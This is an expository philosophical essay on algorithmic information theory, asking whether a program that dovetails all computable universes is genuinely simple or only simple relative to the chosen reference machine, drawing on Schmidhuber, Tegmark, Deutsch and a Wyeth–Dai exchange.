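# Is a Dovetailed Universe Simple? Circularity and the Choice of Reference Machine in Universal Priors

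## Universal machines, dovetailing and the universal prior

Algorithmic information theory, developed in the 1960s, measures the simplicity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of it. A program of a few lines can run every possible program in turn, so its output contains the history of every computable universe. Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) concluded in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* that a set-up in which all these universes run is simpler than one in which only ours does. Some people take this set-up seriously as a hypothesis about where we are. Others object that a program's length depends on the computer it is written for, and that this program is short only because its defenders measure it on a computer that can already run every program. The dispute is about whether the shortness of a program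 is evidence about the world.

### Machines and programs

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that models how someone follows a fixed procedure. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The table determines which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. According to the Church–Turing thesis, anything that a person could compute by a fixed procedure can be computed by some Turing machine. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, take this to cover essentially every environment that science studies, because scientific models consist of precise rules. They give the machine a source of random bits to account for the random events of quantum mechanics.

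Work on induction mostly uses a variant called the monotone machine. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a machine that reads its input one bit at a time, calculates on separate work tapes, and prints its results on an output tape where it can add new bits but never change old ones. The program is the string of bits that the machine reads. The program need not halt, which is useful because the history of a universe may have no end. Schmidhuber's 1997 paper represents such a history as a string that lists the state of the universe at each successive moment, separated by commas. This assumes that time is discrete and that finitely many bits describe each state.

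Some machines can imitate all the others. A machine U is universal if for every machine T there is a fixed string t such that U, reading t followed by any program p, prints exactly what T prints on p:

U(tp) = T(p) for every p.

The string t is the translation string for T, and its length is the translation constant. Programmers would call t an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs in another. Definitions of universality vary, as *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) points out, and some require little more than that a machine "can emulate any other machine". Requiring that the translation string simply be placed in front of the program is stricter. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) calls this universality "by adjunction", and the prior defined below depends on it. There are infinitely many universal machines, one for each way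 of encoding machines as strings. The reference machine is the one chosen as the standard for measuring program lengths.

### Programs that mark their own end

A universal machine reads a single undivided stream of bits, so the translation string must be written in a self-delimiting form that shows where it stops and the program starts. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) gives the simplest such form, which encodes a string of n bits as n ones, then a zero, then the string itself. For example, 01101 becomes 11111001101. The machine counts five ones before the first zero, then reads the next five bits as the string.

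This doubles the length of every string. A shorter code encodes only the length redundantly. Schmidhuber writes the length in binary with each digit doubled, adds 01 as an end mark, and then gives the string itself. For a string of 1,000 bits, the first code takes 2,001 bits and the second takes 1,022.

Programs written in such a form are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. This property lets us treat program lengths as probabilities. If a fair coin decides each bit of the input, the chance that the input begins with a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the length of p in bits. No input can begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other, so the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality.

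Without the prefix-free condition, the sum diverges, as Vitányi notes. An ordinary universal machine, which can detect where its input ends, has some c-bit string that makes it output whatever follows and halt. So at every length greater than c, at least a fraction 2^(−c) of the strings are halting programs, and each such length adds at least 2^(−c) to the sum.

### Dovetailing

Now suppose someone wants to run all programs on one machine. Taking them one after another fails, because some programs never halt, and Turing proved that no algorithm can tell in every case which ones those are. The first endless program would block all the rest. (Most interesting universes would be endless programs.) A dovetailer avoids the trouble by giving each program a few steps at a time:

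1. List all bit strings by length, and within each length in numerical order. Set k to 1.
2. Add the k-th string on the list to the set of running programs, with a blank work tape of its own.
3. Carry out one further step of every program in the set, passing over any that have halted.
4. Raise k by 1 and return to instruction 2.

The first four passes, or phases, look like this.

| Phase | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
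|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | – | – |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | – |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |

Step j of program i runs in phase i + j − 1, so every step of every program eventually runs. For example, the thousandth step of the fiftieth program runs in phase 1,049, and by the end of that phase the dovetailer has carried out at most 550,725 steps. The algorithm's text stays the same as it takes on more programs. But it needs a routine that can carry out the next step of any program, given only the program's text, so it either contains an imitation of a universal machine or uses the one it runs on.

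Other schedules divide the time differently. In Schmidhuber's 1997 version, the first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so program number k gets one step in 2^k. This slows each program by a constant factor, but the factor can be enormous. A ten-bit program is at position 1,024 or later on a list ordered by length, so it gets at most one step in 2^1024.

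The weighted schedule in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, which Schmidhuber adapted from a search method of Leonid Levin's, delays short programs much less than the schedule of 1997. In phase k it runs every program p of at most k bits, from the beginning, for 2^(k−|p|) steps. In phase 3 a one-bit program would get four steps, a two-bit program two, and a three-bit program one. In phase 4 these allowances double, and four-bit programs get one step each. Because the quantities 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1, phase k takes at most 2^k steps, and phases 1 through k together take fewer than 2^(k+1). A ten-bit program that needs 1,024 steps to print something will get them in phase 20, after at most about two million steps of the whole computation. The overhead is a factor of about 2,000, compared with a factor of more than three hundred digits under the 1997 schedule. Within each phase a program's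 allowance is proportional to 2^(−|p|), which is also the probability of generating that program by coin tosses.

The measure below depends only on a program's length, so a slow dovetailer scores the same as a fast one of equal length.

### Complexity, for finite and endless outputs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on reference machine U is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

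K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the best program for the random number has to contain all its digits. Most strings are like the random number. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

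No algorithm computes K_U for every string. A dovetailer can search for programs that print x and record the length of the shortest one found so far, which eventually equals K_U(x). But at any point a shorter program that will print x may still be running, so in general we can't tell when the recorded length is final.

A dovetailer never halts, so the definition as it stands doesn't give its output a complexity. Schmidhuber extends the definition to an endless string x by taking the length of the shortest program whose output converges to x, meaning that each bit of x eventually appears and then never changes. On a monotone machine, printed bits never change, so the program only has to print x bit by bit and nothing else. For a finite string x, he adds a second measure, the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, whatever comes afterwards.

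To apply this to a dovetailer, we first have to specify what it prints. For instance, it might print each new bit that any of its programs outputs, along with that program's number. This produces one endless record, whose complexity on U is at most the length of the dovetailing program on U. That bound applies to the record as a whole. The history of one universe, which is scattered in pieces through the record, is a different string and may be far more complex.

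### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to turn program length into a probability for data. Feed the reference machine with fair coin flips and ask how likely it is that the output begins with x. The answer is the universal prior:

M_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal programs p for which U's output begins with x.

A program is "minimal" if removing its last bit stops it from producing x. This condition prevents the sum from counting the same program again with unused bits at the end.

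Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same formula without coins. They give equal weight to every string of some large fixed length. If that length is ten bits, for example, there are 1,024 strings, and any three-bit program begins 128 of them. If the program prints x, those 128 strings print x as well, and together they hold one eighth of the weight, which is 2^(−3). Shorter programs get more weight because more long strings begin with them. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The equal weights apply to the inputs of U, however, and not to the histories that U prints. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* notes that nobody could learn anything from the past if histories were uniformly random, whereas uniformly random code produces histories with a good deal of regularity.

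M_U is a semimeasure rather than an ordinary probability distribution. M_U(x0) and M_U(x1) may add up to less than M_U(x), since a program can print x and then nothing more. No program can compute M_U exactly, but a dovetailer can approximate it from below. It runs all programs and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a new minimal program p has printed x, so the total rises towards M_U(x).

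We can also write the same function in terms of hypotheses, which philosophers may find more natural. A hypothesis ν assigns each finite string x a probability ν(x) that the data begin with x. It is semicomputable if some program can approximate those probabilities from below. A deterministic law is a semicomputable hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to every beginning of a single computable sequence and 0 to all other strings. A fair coin is also one, and assigns each string of n bits the probability 2^(−n). The semicomputable hypotheses are exactly those that monotone machines generate from random input.

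Now look again at the coin flips going into U. The first stretch of them happens to form the translation string t of some machine T, with chance 2^(−|t|), and the flips that follow serve as random input to T. Adding up over all machines, and grouping those that yield the same hypothesis, gives

M_U(x) = Σ w_ν · ν(x),

a weighted average over all semicomputable hypotheses, where the weight w_ν is the total chance of tossing a translation string for a machine that yields ν. This is the proof in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, for a machine U that prints nothing unless its input begins with a translation string. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* states the result for universal machines in general, along with its converse: every mixture that gives each semicomputable hypothesis a positive weight, provided the weights are themselves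 semicomputable, equals M_U for some universal machine U. To choose a machine is thus to choose a set of weights, and the other way round. Many authors use the weights 2^(−K(ν)), with K(ν) the length of the shortest description of the hypothesis. The resulting mixture agrees with M_U up to a constant factor.

A sum over deterministic programs can equal an average that includes hypotheses of pure chance because the programs' input can be random. The copying program, for example, prints whatever bits follow its own few bits on the input, so when those are coin flips, it behaves as a fair coin. In the first form of the prior, each random event in a history requires additional program bits, which correspond to a low probability under ν in the second form.

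The prior is called universal because M_U(x) ≥ w_ν · ν(x) for every semicomputable hypothesis ν, which follows directly from the mixture. However much data there is, the prior gives it at least a fixed fraction, w_ν, of the probability that ν gives it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the bound with 2^(−|t|) as the fraction. A universal prior still includes assumptions. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), every prior expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, and in that sense no prior is universal.

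### From bits to odds

A program p of length |p| bits has weight 2^(−|p|), so a program k bits shorter than another is favored by prior odds of 2^k to one. The odds are two to one for a difference of one bit, 1,024 to one for ten bits, about a million to one for twenty, and about 10^30 to one for a hundred. Arguments in this area often depend on whether part of a hypothesis adds ten bits or a thousand to the program's length.

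Bayes' rule then updates the weight of each hypothesis by multiplying it by the probability the hypothesis gave to the observed data. For prediction, *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the probability that symbol a comes next after x as M_U(xa) / M_U(x).

This example uses a toy machine on which only four hypotheses have nonzero weight. Their lengths are invented, the data are 0101, and weights are in units of 1/256.

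| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Weight before data | Weight after 0101 | Chance that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2 | 64 | 4 | 1/2 |
| All zeros | 3 | 32 | 0 | – |
| 0 and 1 alternate for ever | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 0101, then only ones | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second bit of the data eliminates "all zeros". The fair coin survives, but it gave each observed bit a probability of only one half, so its weight has halved four times. It began three bits ahead of the alternating hypothesis, at odds of eight to one. The two were level after three observations, and the alternating hypothesis leads by two to one after the fourth. The probability that the next bit is 0 is (2 + 8)/13, or about 77 per cent. If it is 0, the last hypothesis is eliminated and the alternating one holds 80 per cent of the remaining weight. The full prior behaves similarly on simple data. *Realism about the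 external world* (2026) notes that the probability the prior gives to another one approaches 1 after a long enough run of nothing but ones.

The lengths in the table are specific to the toy machine. On another machine the fair coin might take eight bits and "0101, then only ones" might take two. With the two lengths swapped in this way, the same four observations would put the probability of a 0 at about 11 per cent. The invariance theorem limits such differences in length to a constant that depends on the two machines and not on the data. But K_U, M_U, the weights w_ν and every count of bits used in the odds still depend on U. *Foundations of Probability Theory for AI* (2013) acknowledges that the prior depends on which universal machine one uses.

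## The case that a dovetailed universe is simple

If we fix an ordinary universal machine as the reference machine, the dovetailer is a short program. People who take a dovetailed universe seriously expect a program that computes only our universe to be much longer.

### Schmidhuber's Great Programmer

Schmidhuber opens his 1997 paper with a Great Programmer who wrote a program that runs all possible universes, meaning all computable ones, on a Big Computer. Ours is one of them. Schmidhuber remarks that the Great Programmer doesn't have to be very smart, because living things will appear in some of the universes whether or not he could recognize them.

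The argument compares a program that computes the history of one arbitrarily chosen universe with the dovetailer, which computes all universes. The first program is almost certain to be long, because a history is a string and most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. The dovetailer can be short because it contains no particular history. Schmidhuber concludes that computing all universes requires much less information than computing just one.

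The argument concerns an "arbitrarily chosen" universe, and ours doesn't look arbitrarily chosen. Schmidhuber himself counts it among the few highly regular ones, where every electron seems to behave like every other. A program for a regular universe needs only the initial state and the laws that turn each state into the next, and these might be short. So the scarcity of short programs doesn't by itself show that the dovetailer is shorter than a program for our universe.

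Schmidhuber's case is strongest if our universe contains true noise. Schrödinger's equation is short, but on the usual reading of quantum mechanics it gives only probabilities for what happens next. Each actual outcome is extra information, and a program that prints only our history has to contain all of it. Giving likely outcomes shorter codes can save some bits, but the total still grows with the length of the history. The dovetailer needs none of this information, because for every finite sequence of outcomes it eventually reaches a program that prints that sequence.

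This also yields something like Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. In Schmidhuber's view, however, worlds don't really split, because different programs print the same history for a while and then their outputs begin to differ.

The noise might also be pseudorandom, meaning that it looks random but a short algorithm generates it. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber predicts that the timing of neutron decays follows some short and fast algorithm, while conceding that there was no empirical evidence for one. If he is right, a program for our universe consists of the laws, the initial state and the noise generator, and its length stays fixed however old the universe gets. The dovetailer might still be shorter, but only if the routine for running arbitrary programs takes fewer bits than physics does, and we can't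 determine that from the scarcity of short programs.

The later paper also gives a reason for running everything, and this one doesn't depend on length. If someone instead draws a single universe from the universal prior by feeding coin flips to a machine, the explanation of that universe depends on a random string, and random strings have no compact explanation. Running every possible input removes the need for coin flips. Schmidhuber adds that this takes surprisingly little extra time, since the weighted schedule slows each universe by only a constant factor. This weakens the objection that the dovetailer wastes computing time.

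### Collections and their members

Schmidhuber's comparison relies on the more general fact that a collection can be simpler than most of its members. Bit strings are the clearest example.

A program that prints all strings of n bits in numerical order needs only a counting loop, of some fixed length c, and the number n. For n = 1,000, the self-delimiting form of n takes 22 bits, so the whole program takes c + 22 bits. It prints 2^1000 strings, a number with 302 digits. For almost all of these strings, a program that prints only that string needs at least 990 bits, by the earlier count of short programs. The table compares these two programs with one that prints n zeros, using a loop of length d.

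| n | Bits for all n-bit strings | Bits for one typical n-bit string | Bits for n zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at most c + 22 | at least 990 | at most d + 22 |
| 1,000,000 | at most c + 42 | at least 999,990 | at most d + 42 |
| 1,000,000,000 | at most c + 62 | at least 999,999,990 | at most d + 62 |

A program for one typical string has to contain the information that distinguishes that string from all the others, which a program that lists every string doesn't need.

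In general, a large collection with a simple rule is simpler than its typical members. The string of zeros is not typical, and it is about as simple as the whole list. Most collections also lack a simple rule. There are 2^(2^n) collections of n-bit strings, and most take about 2^n bits to describe, one bit per string to mark it as in or out. And if n is only ten, the counting loop may well be longer than any of the strings it prints. Whether our universe is typical in this sense or more like the string of zeros is again the question about noise.

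Defenders of the dovetailer also have to explain why we shouldn't suppose that we live in the list of all strings instead. A program that Schmidhuber calls ALPHABET prints all bit strings in order of size, and so eventually prints every finite stretch of every universe's history. It is presumably even shorter than the dovetailer, because it doesn't have to run other programs.

Schmidhuber's own answer is based on time, since ALPHABET prints about 2^n strings before it reaches a run of n ones, and it never prints an infinite history. The more important difference for the argument seems to be that ALPHABET prints each string of a given length exactly once, so orderly histories are no more common than noise. When a machine runs all inputs of some large fixed length, histories with short programs appear far more often, for the same reason that the universal prior favors them. If we should expect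 to find ourselves in the kind of history that appears often, the dovetailer leads us to expect a regular world and ALPHABET doesn't. But this argument relies on more than the shortness of the program that produces everything.

### Tegmark's mathematical structures

The cosmologist Max Tegmark came to a similar view from physics. In *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996), he argued that the universe as a whole has an algorithmic information content close to zero. He assumed that its wave function had a simple form shortly after the big bang. The uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly uniform state, so this early state was a superposition of many slightly different ones. Gravity then amplified the differences until the wave function contained a branch in which the Earth formed here, another in which it formed a meter further north, and so on. Observers see only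 one branch because large objects constantly interact with their surroundings.

The initial state and the equation are enough to describe all the branches together, but describing one branch takes an enormous amount of further information. If Tegmark is right about the early state, quantum mechanics alone produces a collection simpler than its members, without a Great Programmer.

In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, Tegmark goes much further and proposes that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. He defends this against the objection that it wastes an infinity of worlds. He argues that the objection must be about wasted information rather than wasted space or atoms, because we readily accept an infinite universe that we will mostly never see if it makes for a simpler theory. But a whole set can take less information to specify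 than one of its members. A few equations specify the set of all solutions to Einstein's field equations for a perfect fluid, while specifying a single solution requires vast amounts of initial data. Tegmark concludes that the ensemble of all mathematical structures has "virtually no algorithmic complexity at all".

He later sorted multiverses into levels, and *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) describes what we no longer have to specify at each level. If space is infinite and every initial condition occurs somewhere (Level I), we don't have to specify ours. If there are regions with different physical constants (Level II), we don't have to specify the constants. If all mathematical structures exist (Level IV), we don't have "to specify anything at all".

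*The Mathematical Universe* (2007) uses the principle to argue that other universes exist. Suppose that a complete description of our observable universe takes 10^100 bits. Then either the fundamental theory takes at least that many bits, or it describes more than we observe and the extra bits specify which part we are in. So a physicist who hopes for a theory that fits on a page should expect a multiverse. This argument requires the 10^100 bits to be incompressible. Tegmark thinks it unlikely that the information in the stars' positions can be compressed to almost nothing, because the leading account of the early universe predicts random fluctuations. He and Schmidhuber thus disagree about noise, and the larger collection has a greater advantage on Tegmark's view.

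Schmidhuber's multiverse consists of histories that programs compute, while Tegmark's consists of mathematical structures, which a computer would only have to describe, without working through their histories step by step. *Why Occam's Razor* maps each multiverse into the other. Symbols, axioms and rules describe a mathematical structure, and a program can list every theorem that follows from them, so each of Tegmark's structures corresponds to some program. Conversely, the collection of all programs is itself a mathematical structure, so it belongs to Tegmark's multiverse.

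Structures and programs don't correspond as closely as this suggests. *The Mathematical Universe* points out that one set of axioms often describes many structures, as the axioms for groups describe every group. A program that lists the theorems about groups therefore doesn't specify any particular group.

Tegmark's claim of near-zero complexity is also less exact than Schmidhuber's. Kolmogorov complexity applies to things that a program can print, and no program can print a structure whose relations are uncomputable. The phrase "all mathematical structures" is short, but it isn't a program. Tegmark considers restricting the ensemble to computable structures, but their union still isn't a computable structure, because it has infinitely many defining relations.

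Tegmark at first gave all structures equal weight, and Schmidhuber objected that infinitely many things can't all have the same nonzero probability. In 2007 Tegmark considered a weight of 2^(−n) for a structure that takes n bits to describe. He called it a major concern that these weights depend on how one encodes structures as bits, and he saw no obvious candidate for the right encoding.

### From short to probable

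None of this yet makes the dovetailer probable. In his 1997 paper, Schmidhuber claims only that a set-up with all universes is more attractive "from an esthetical point of view that favors simple explanations". Later in the paper, he uses the universal prior to ask whether a short program produces our own history, and answers that it probably does, because a string gets most of its probability from its shortest programs. But he never assigns a probability to the dovetailer itself.

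In October 1999, a contributor to an internet mailing list who signed himself Hal raised a difficulty for Schmidhuber's approach. The dovetailer is very short, he wrote, "and hence is the most likely universe for us to live in". He saw no objective way to exclude it for creating more than one universe. Christopher Maloney (1999), in *Re: Turing vs math*, replied that this was no difficulty. For him, the whole appeal of the idea that everything exists was that it takes no information.

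Wei Dai, who ran that mailing list, made the positive case again in a 2025 online discussion. He argued that Tegmark's Level IV as a whole is much less complex than any specific universe within it, such as the one we appear to live in, so it is simpler to suppose that the whole exists than that only one universe does. Some of the structures in Level IV may be uncomputable, so he needs a more general notion of complexity than Kolmogorov's, but he didn't define one. He relied on two comparisons from the computable case. One was the dovetailer, and the other was that a universal machine needs no input to behave like itself, so its translation string can be empty, whereas it needs at least some bits to behave like a particular non-universal machine.

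Dai's conclusion is more cautious than Hal's "most likely". He suggests that the universe might be a dovetailing program, or a bank of universal machines that doubles at every step, with a 0 added to the input of one copy and a 1 to the other. These are two of many hypothetical universes that contain a whole multiverse of this kind. Such hypotheses seem to him self-consistent and not particularly contrived, and he expects them together to keep a non-negligible weight, which we have to consider when we make decisions. He doubts that even a superintelligence could rule them all out. He also thinks that a single universe would leave it unexplained why conditions happen to allow intelligent life.

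"Non-negligible" has to mean non-negligible compared with the alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that a dovetailer takes 500 bits and the shortest program for our universe alone takes 1,500. The dovetailer's prior weight is only 2^(−500), or about 3 × 10^(−151), but its odds against the longer program start at 2^1000 to one in its favor. Dai suspects that observations can't lower the weight of these hypotheses any further, which is plausible because some program in the dovetailer prints whatever we might observe. But our observations don't support a hypothesis that allows for every observation unless it makes ours more likely than others.

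Dai prefers Tegmark's multiverse to Schmidhuber's. Our universe looks computable to him, but nobody has shown that it is, and he wants to allow for uncomputable universes. He still uses the dovetailer as his example because it is more concrete and easier to imagine than an infinite collection of structures that somehow have more or less reality depending on how simple they are. I think the example also strengthens his case, because the dovetailer is the only version of the hypothesis for which anyone can write down a program and count its bits.

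### The premises

The argument needs three assumptions:

1. The length of a hypothesis's shortest program on the reference machine measures how simple the hypothesis is.
2. On that measure, everything together is simpler than our universe alone.
3. A simpler hypothesis is more probable, other things being equal.

Some critics reject program length as the measure. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark's 1996 paper, claims that physics deals only with apparent information, which is what observers perceive within a single branch. If so, a short description of all the branches together is no merit in a physical theory. The charge of circularity is also an objection to the measure, since a universal machine makes the program that runs everything short from the outset. Dai replies that infinite collections would be simple on most other measures too.

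The claim that everything together is simpler than our universe alone depends on the choice of machine. Hal pointed out in the same exchange that building any large program into a universal machine makes that program very short on that machine. Defenders appeal to the invariance theorem or look for a natural machine that would exclude such tricks.

Other disputes concern the step from simplicity to probability. A program that prints everything doesn't single out our observations, and specifying where they occur in its output may take as many bits as the dovetailer saves. If the reference machine is only a feature of the reasoner, a program's shortness may be better evidence about the reasoner than about what exists. Evidence can correct a poor choice of machine, as some people hope, but only where the competing hypotheses predict different observations. Simulation hypotheses raise all three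 issues because they compare the dovetailer with computers that someone built inside another world, and the prior odds between them depend on the lengths of their programs.

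## The objection that the simplicity is circular

Wei Dai made his case for the dovetailer in a discussion with Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in algorithmic information theory. Wyeth agreed that the dovetailer is a short program but doubted that this is a reason to believe in a dovetailed universe.

### The exchange between Wyeth and Dai

The discussion began in 2025 with Wyeth's essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent keeps the commitments it would have made before learning anything about its surroundings. Some people motivate the theory by imagining an agent that plans for a whole multiverse. Wyeth saw no direct reason to think such a multiverse is real, though he couldn't rule it out. He suspected a mind projection fallacy, the mistake of taking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world.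 In his view, agents reason about many computable worlds to do well in the one they inhabit.

Dai answered that Tegmark's multiverse as a whole is less complex than any particular universe in it. Wyeth replied that he didn't want to take algorithmic information theory so literally. He called the universal machine with random input "a convenient but fictional model", which is sometimes easier to think about than a weighted average over hypotheses. He also objected that we would still need to locate ourselves in the multiverse.

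Dai then asked whether even a superintelligence could rule the dovetailer out. Wyeth distinguished two claims. The first, H, is that our universe is a dovetailed computation or something similar, such as a member of an infinite mathematical multiverse in which simpler structures have more reality. The second, Q, is that taking H seriously is a philosophical mistake that a superintelligence would see through. He gave H a probability of about 33 per cent. He held that H and Q can't both be true, so Q could have at most the remaining 67 per cent. He put Q towards the upper end of that range, so he expected a superintelligence to reject H.

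This is consistent, since we often think that someone with more information would probably find a claim false, without being sure of it. But Dai wanted to know why Q was so high. Observations didn't seem able to lower H any further, and nobody had even outlined a philosophical argument that H was a mistake.

Wyeth objected that this was circular. Dai presumably considered a dovetailed universe simple because a short program describes it. But if we already judge simplicity by how hard things are to implement on a universal machine, then of course it is simple to dovetail all the programs for that machine. Wyeth asked for support from outside algorithmic information theory. He took the universal prior's predictions seriously because the field has results showing that it is, more or less, the best predictor in its class, but he saw no reason to take its ontology, or picture of what exists, literally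 as well.

Dai replied that his intuition was broader than algorithmic information theory. An infinite collection can be simpler than most or all finite ones, and he thought this likely to hold for any formal definition of simplicity that doesn't explicitly penalize size or resource use. He challenged Wyeth to outline a definition for which this doesn't hold. He added that our observable universe looks wasteful, so it doesn't seem to come from a distribution that penalizes size.

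Wyeth didn't offer a definition, but he conceded that a collection can be simpler than any of its members, and that we should take the whole collection seriously if our universe is a typical member. For him, the question was therefore whether we live in a typical computable universe, which he treated as roughly the same as a simple one. He put the probability of that at about 33 per cent. He set Q somewhat below the maximum of 67 per cent because the answer might be hard even for a superintelligence to find. He said the discussion was starting to move his intuitions a little towards Dai's.

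"Typical" can't mean here what it meant for bit strings, because most members of the collection are complex if we count them one by one. Simple universes are typical only if we weight each program by 2^(−|p|), so Wyeth's concession seems to use the measure he had just questioned.

Wyeth's objection combines complaints about the choice of machine, about using computation as the measure at all, and about inferring what exists from what predicts well. These three complaints need separate answers.

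### The choice of machine

The complaint about the machine has these premises:

1. The dovetailer has a definite length only relative to a reference machine.
2. Defenders measure it on a machine that can already run every program, so the dovetailer only has to add a schedule.
3. They give no independent reason for measuring on that machine.

The conclusion is that the dovetailer's shortness reflects the machine and tells us nothing about the world.

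An argument is viciously circular if we can support one of its premises only by assuming its conclusion. Defenders of the dovetailer don't do this, because someone who is certain that there is only one universe can still write the program and count its bits.

Universality alone doesn't even guarantee that the dovetailer's program is short. Given an ordinary universal machine U, we can build a machine V that prints the history of our universe if its input begins with 1. If the input begins with 1,000 zeros, V runs the rest of it on U, and on any other input it prints nothing. V is universal because it can imitate every machine that U can. In the earlier illustration, the dovetailer takes 500 bits on U and a program for our universe takes 1,500. On V, the dovetailer takes 1,500 bits and our universe takes one. The odds therefore change from 2^1000 to one in favor of the dovetailer to 2^1499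 to one against it.

So Wyeth's "of course" is right about ordinary machines but not about all universal machines. V is contrived, since its designer put our physics into it. But defenders who dismiss V for this reason must justify the distinction between contrived and ordinary machines. The invariance theorem limits how much program lengths can differ between U and V, but here the limit allows a difference of more than a thousand bits. The argument therefore has an unsupported premise, but Wyeth's word "circular" is too strong.

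Dai's reply tries to avoid the choice of machine by appealing to formal measures in general. For measures based on description length, we can prove most of what he says with a short argument that doesn't mention computers. A language with a finite alphabet has only finitely many descriptions of n characters or fewer. If one of them describes an infinite collection, then only finitely many things have a description that short. Everything else is more complex than the collection, including all but finitely many of the finite things.

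But it doesn't identify which finite things are the exceptions, and our universe might be one of them. Our universe is an exception on V, although some infinite collections are also simpler on V than almost everything finite. Dai asked for a measure on which vast collections aren't simple, but Wyeth only needed a reasonable measure on which our universe is simpler than this particular collection. He could therefore have granted Dai's general claim and kept his objection.

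Dai could give a better reply by appealing to uncertainty about the measure. Suppose we give a one in ten chance that ordinary machines measure simplicity correctly, and suppose that on those machines the dovetailer is overwhelmingly more probable than a single universe. Then our overall credence in the dovetailer is at least about ten per cent, ignoring the penalty for specifying our location in it. To make that credence negligible, Wyeth would have to be nearly certain that ordinary machines are the wrong measure, and a premise's lack of support doesn't justify near certainty that it is false.

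### Computation as the measure

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, we could still ask why the complexity of a universe should have anything to do with computers. The physicist David Deutsch raised this problem for proposals like Tegmark's in *It from Qubit* (2002). Suppose that all possible laws of physics hold somewhere, and that we see ours because observers can exist only under some of them. To predict anything from this, we must be able to say that most worlds with observers have some property. "Most" requires a measure over the possible laws, and Deutsch argues that no such measure exists a priori. Tegmark and others had suggested using the complexity of each law when written as a program. Deutsch asks which theory of computation we should use to define that complexity.

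He thinks only physics can answer this question. Nearly all mathematical functions are uncomputable, and nothing within mathematics makes the computable ones special. They matter to us because the laws of our universe let physical objects compute them. In his view, people who try to derive physics from computation have the explanation backwards.

In a later talk, *What is Computation?*, Deutsch (2008) imagines a physics whose elementary objects are Turing machines and whose laws of motion depend on whether a given program halts. Its inhabitants could compute functions that we call uncomputable, but might be unable to compute some that seem elementary to us. They might have a different idea of what counts as computing something, and they would call different things simple. Deutsch thinks that people who regard our notion of computation as self-evident repeat Immanuel Kant's mistake of regarding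 Euclidean geometry as self-evident, when the geometry of physical space depends on physics.

We can put his argument as follows:

1. Program length measures simplicity only relative to a set of elementary operations.
2. Physical law, and nothing in mathematics, singles out the operations that we treat as elementary.
3. If a measure depends on physical law in this way, it can't explain why that law holds.

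It follows that the length of a law's program can't explain why our universe obeys that law.

The case in which programs can depend on halting supports the first premise much better than Deutsch's 2002 example, the difference between classical and quantum computation. Classical and quantum complexity theory differ mainly in how much time and memory computations need. A classical computer can simulate a quantum one given enough time, so both compute the same functions, and the lengths of their programs differ by at most a constant.

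Access to a halting oracle, a device that reports whether any given program halts, makes a much larger difference. An example is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program, written as a binary fraction. On an ordinary machine, any program that prints the first n digits has at least n bits, less a constant. On a machine with the oracle, one fixed program can compute the digits given n. A million digits therefore take about a million bits on the ordinary machine, but only a constant plus 42 bits with the oracle. The gap keeps growing with n, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover a change in what counts as computation.

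Whether the reasoning is circular depends on what the dovetailer is used for. If someone offers it to explain why our universe has computable laws, and Deutsch is right that only those laws make computation special, then the explanation is circular. Dai mainly offers it as a hypothesis that deserves some credence, and that use is not circular.

Deutsch himself provides most of the reply. He grants that mathematical truth is entirely independent of physics and says that only our knowledge of it depends on physical processes. It is a mathematical truth that a certain machine has a dovetailing program of a certain length, and this would hold even in a world where nobody could build the machine. We may have learned from physics which operations to count as elementary, but we can still use them to compare hypotheses, just as an astronomer who needs optics to build a telescope can still use it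 to study light.

Dai still has to assume that the operations available in our universe are the right ones for comparing universes where other operations might be available. Deutsch thinks that most possible laws don't permit a universal computer, so a collection of all computable universes would leave out most possibilities. Dai's preference for Tegmark's multiverse partly answers this objection, but it leaves him without a program whose bits he can count.

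We might support the assumption by observing that our universe is computable. Dai sees no process in it that can't be analyzed into elementary interactions that each look computable. Wyeth finds this less convincing, because any theory that we can formalize and use for prediction is likely to be computable. We would therefore find computable theories in any universe that we could learn about, whether or not the universe as a whole was computable. For example, repeated measurements of a particle's spin might follow an uncomputable distribution and still look to us like fair coin flips, because we couldn't predict them any better.

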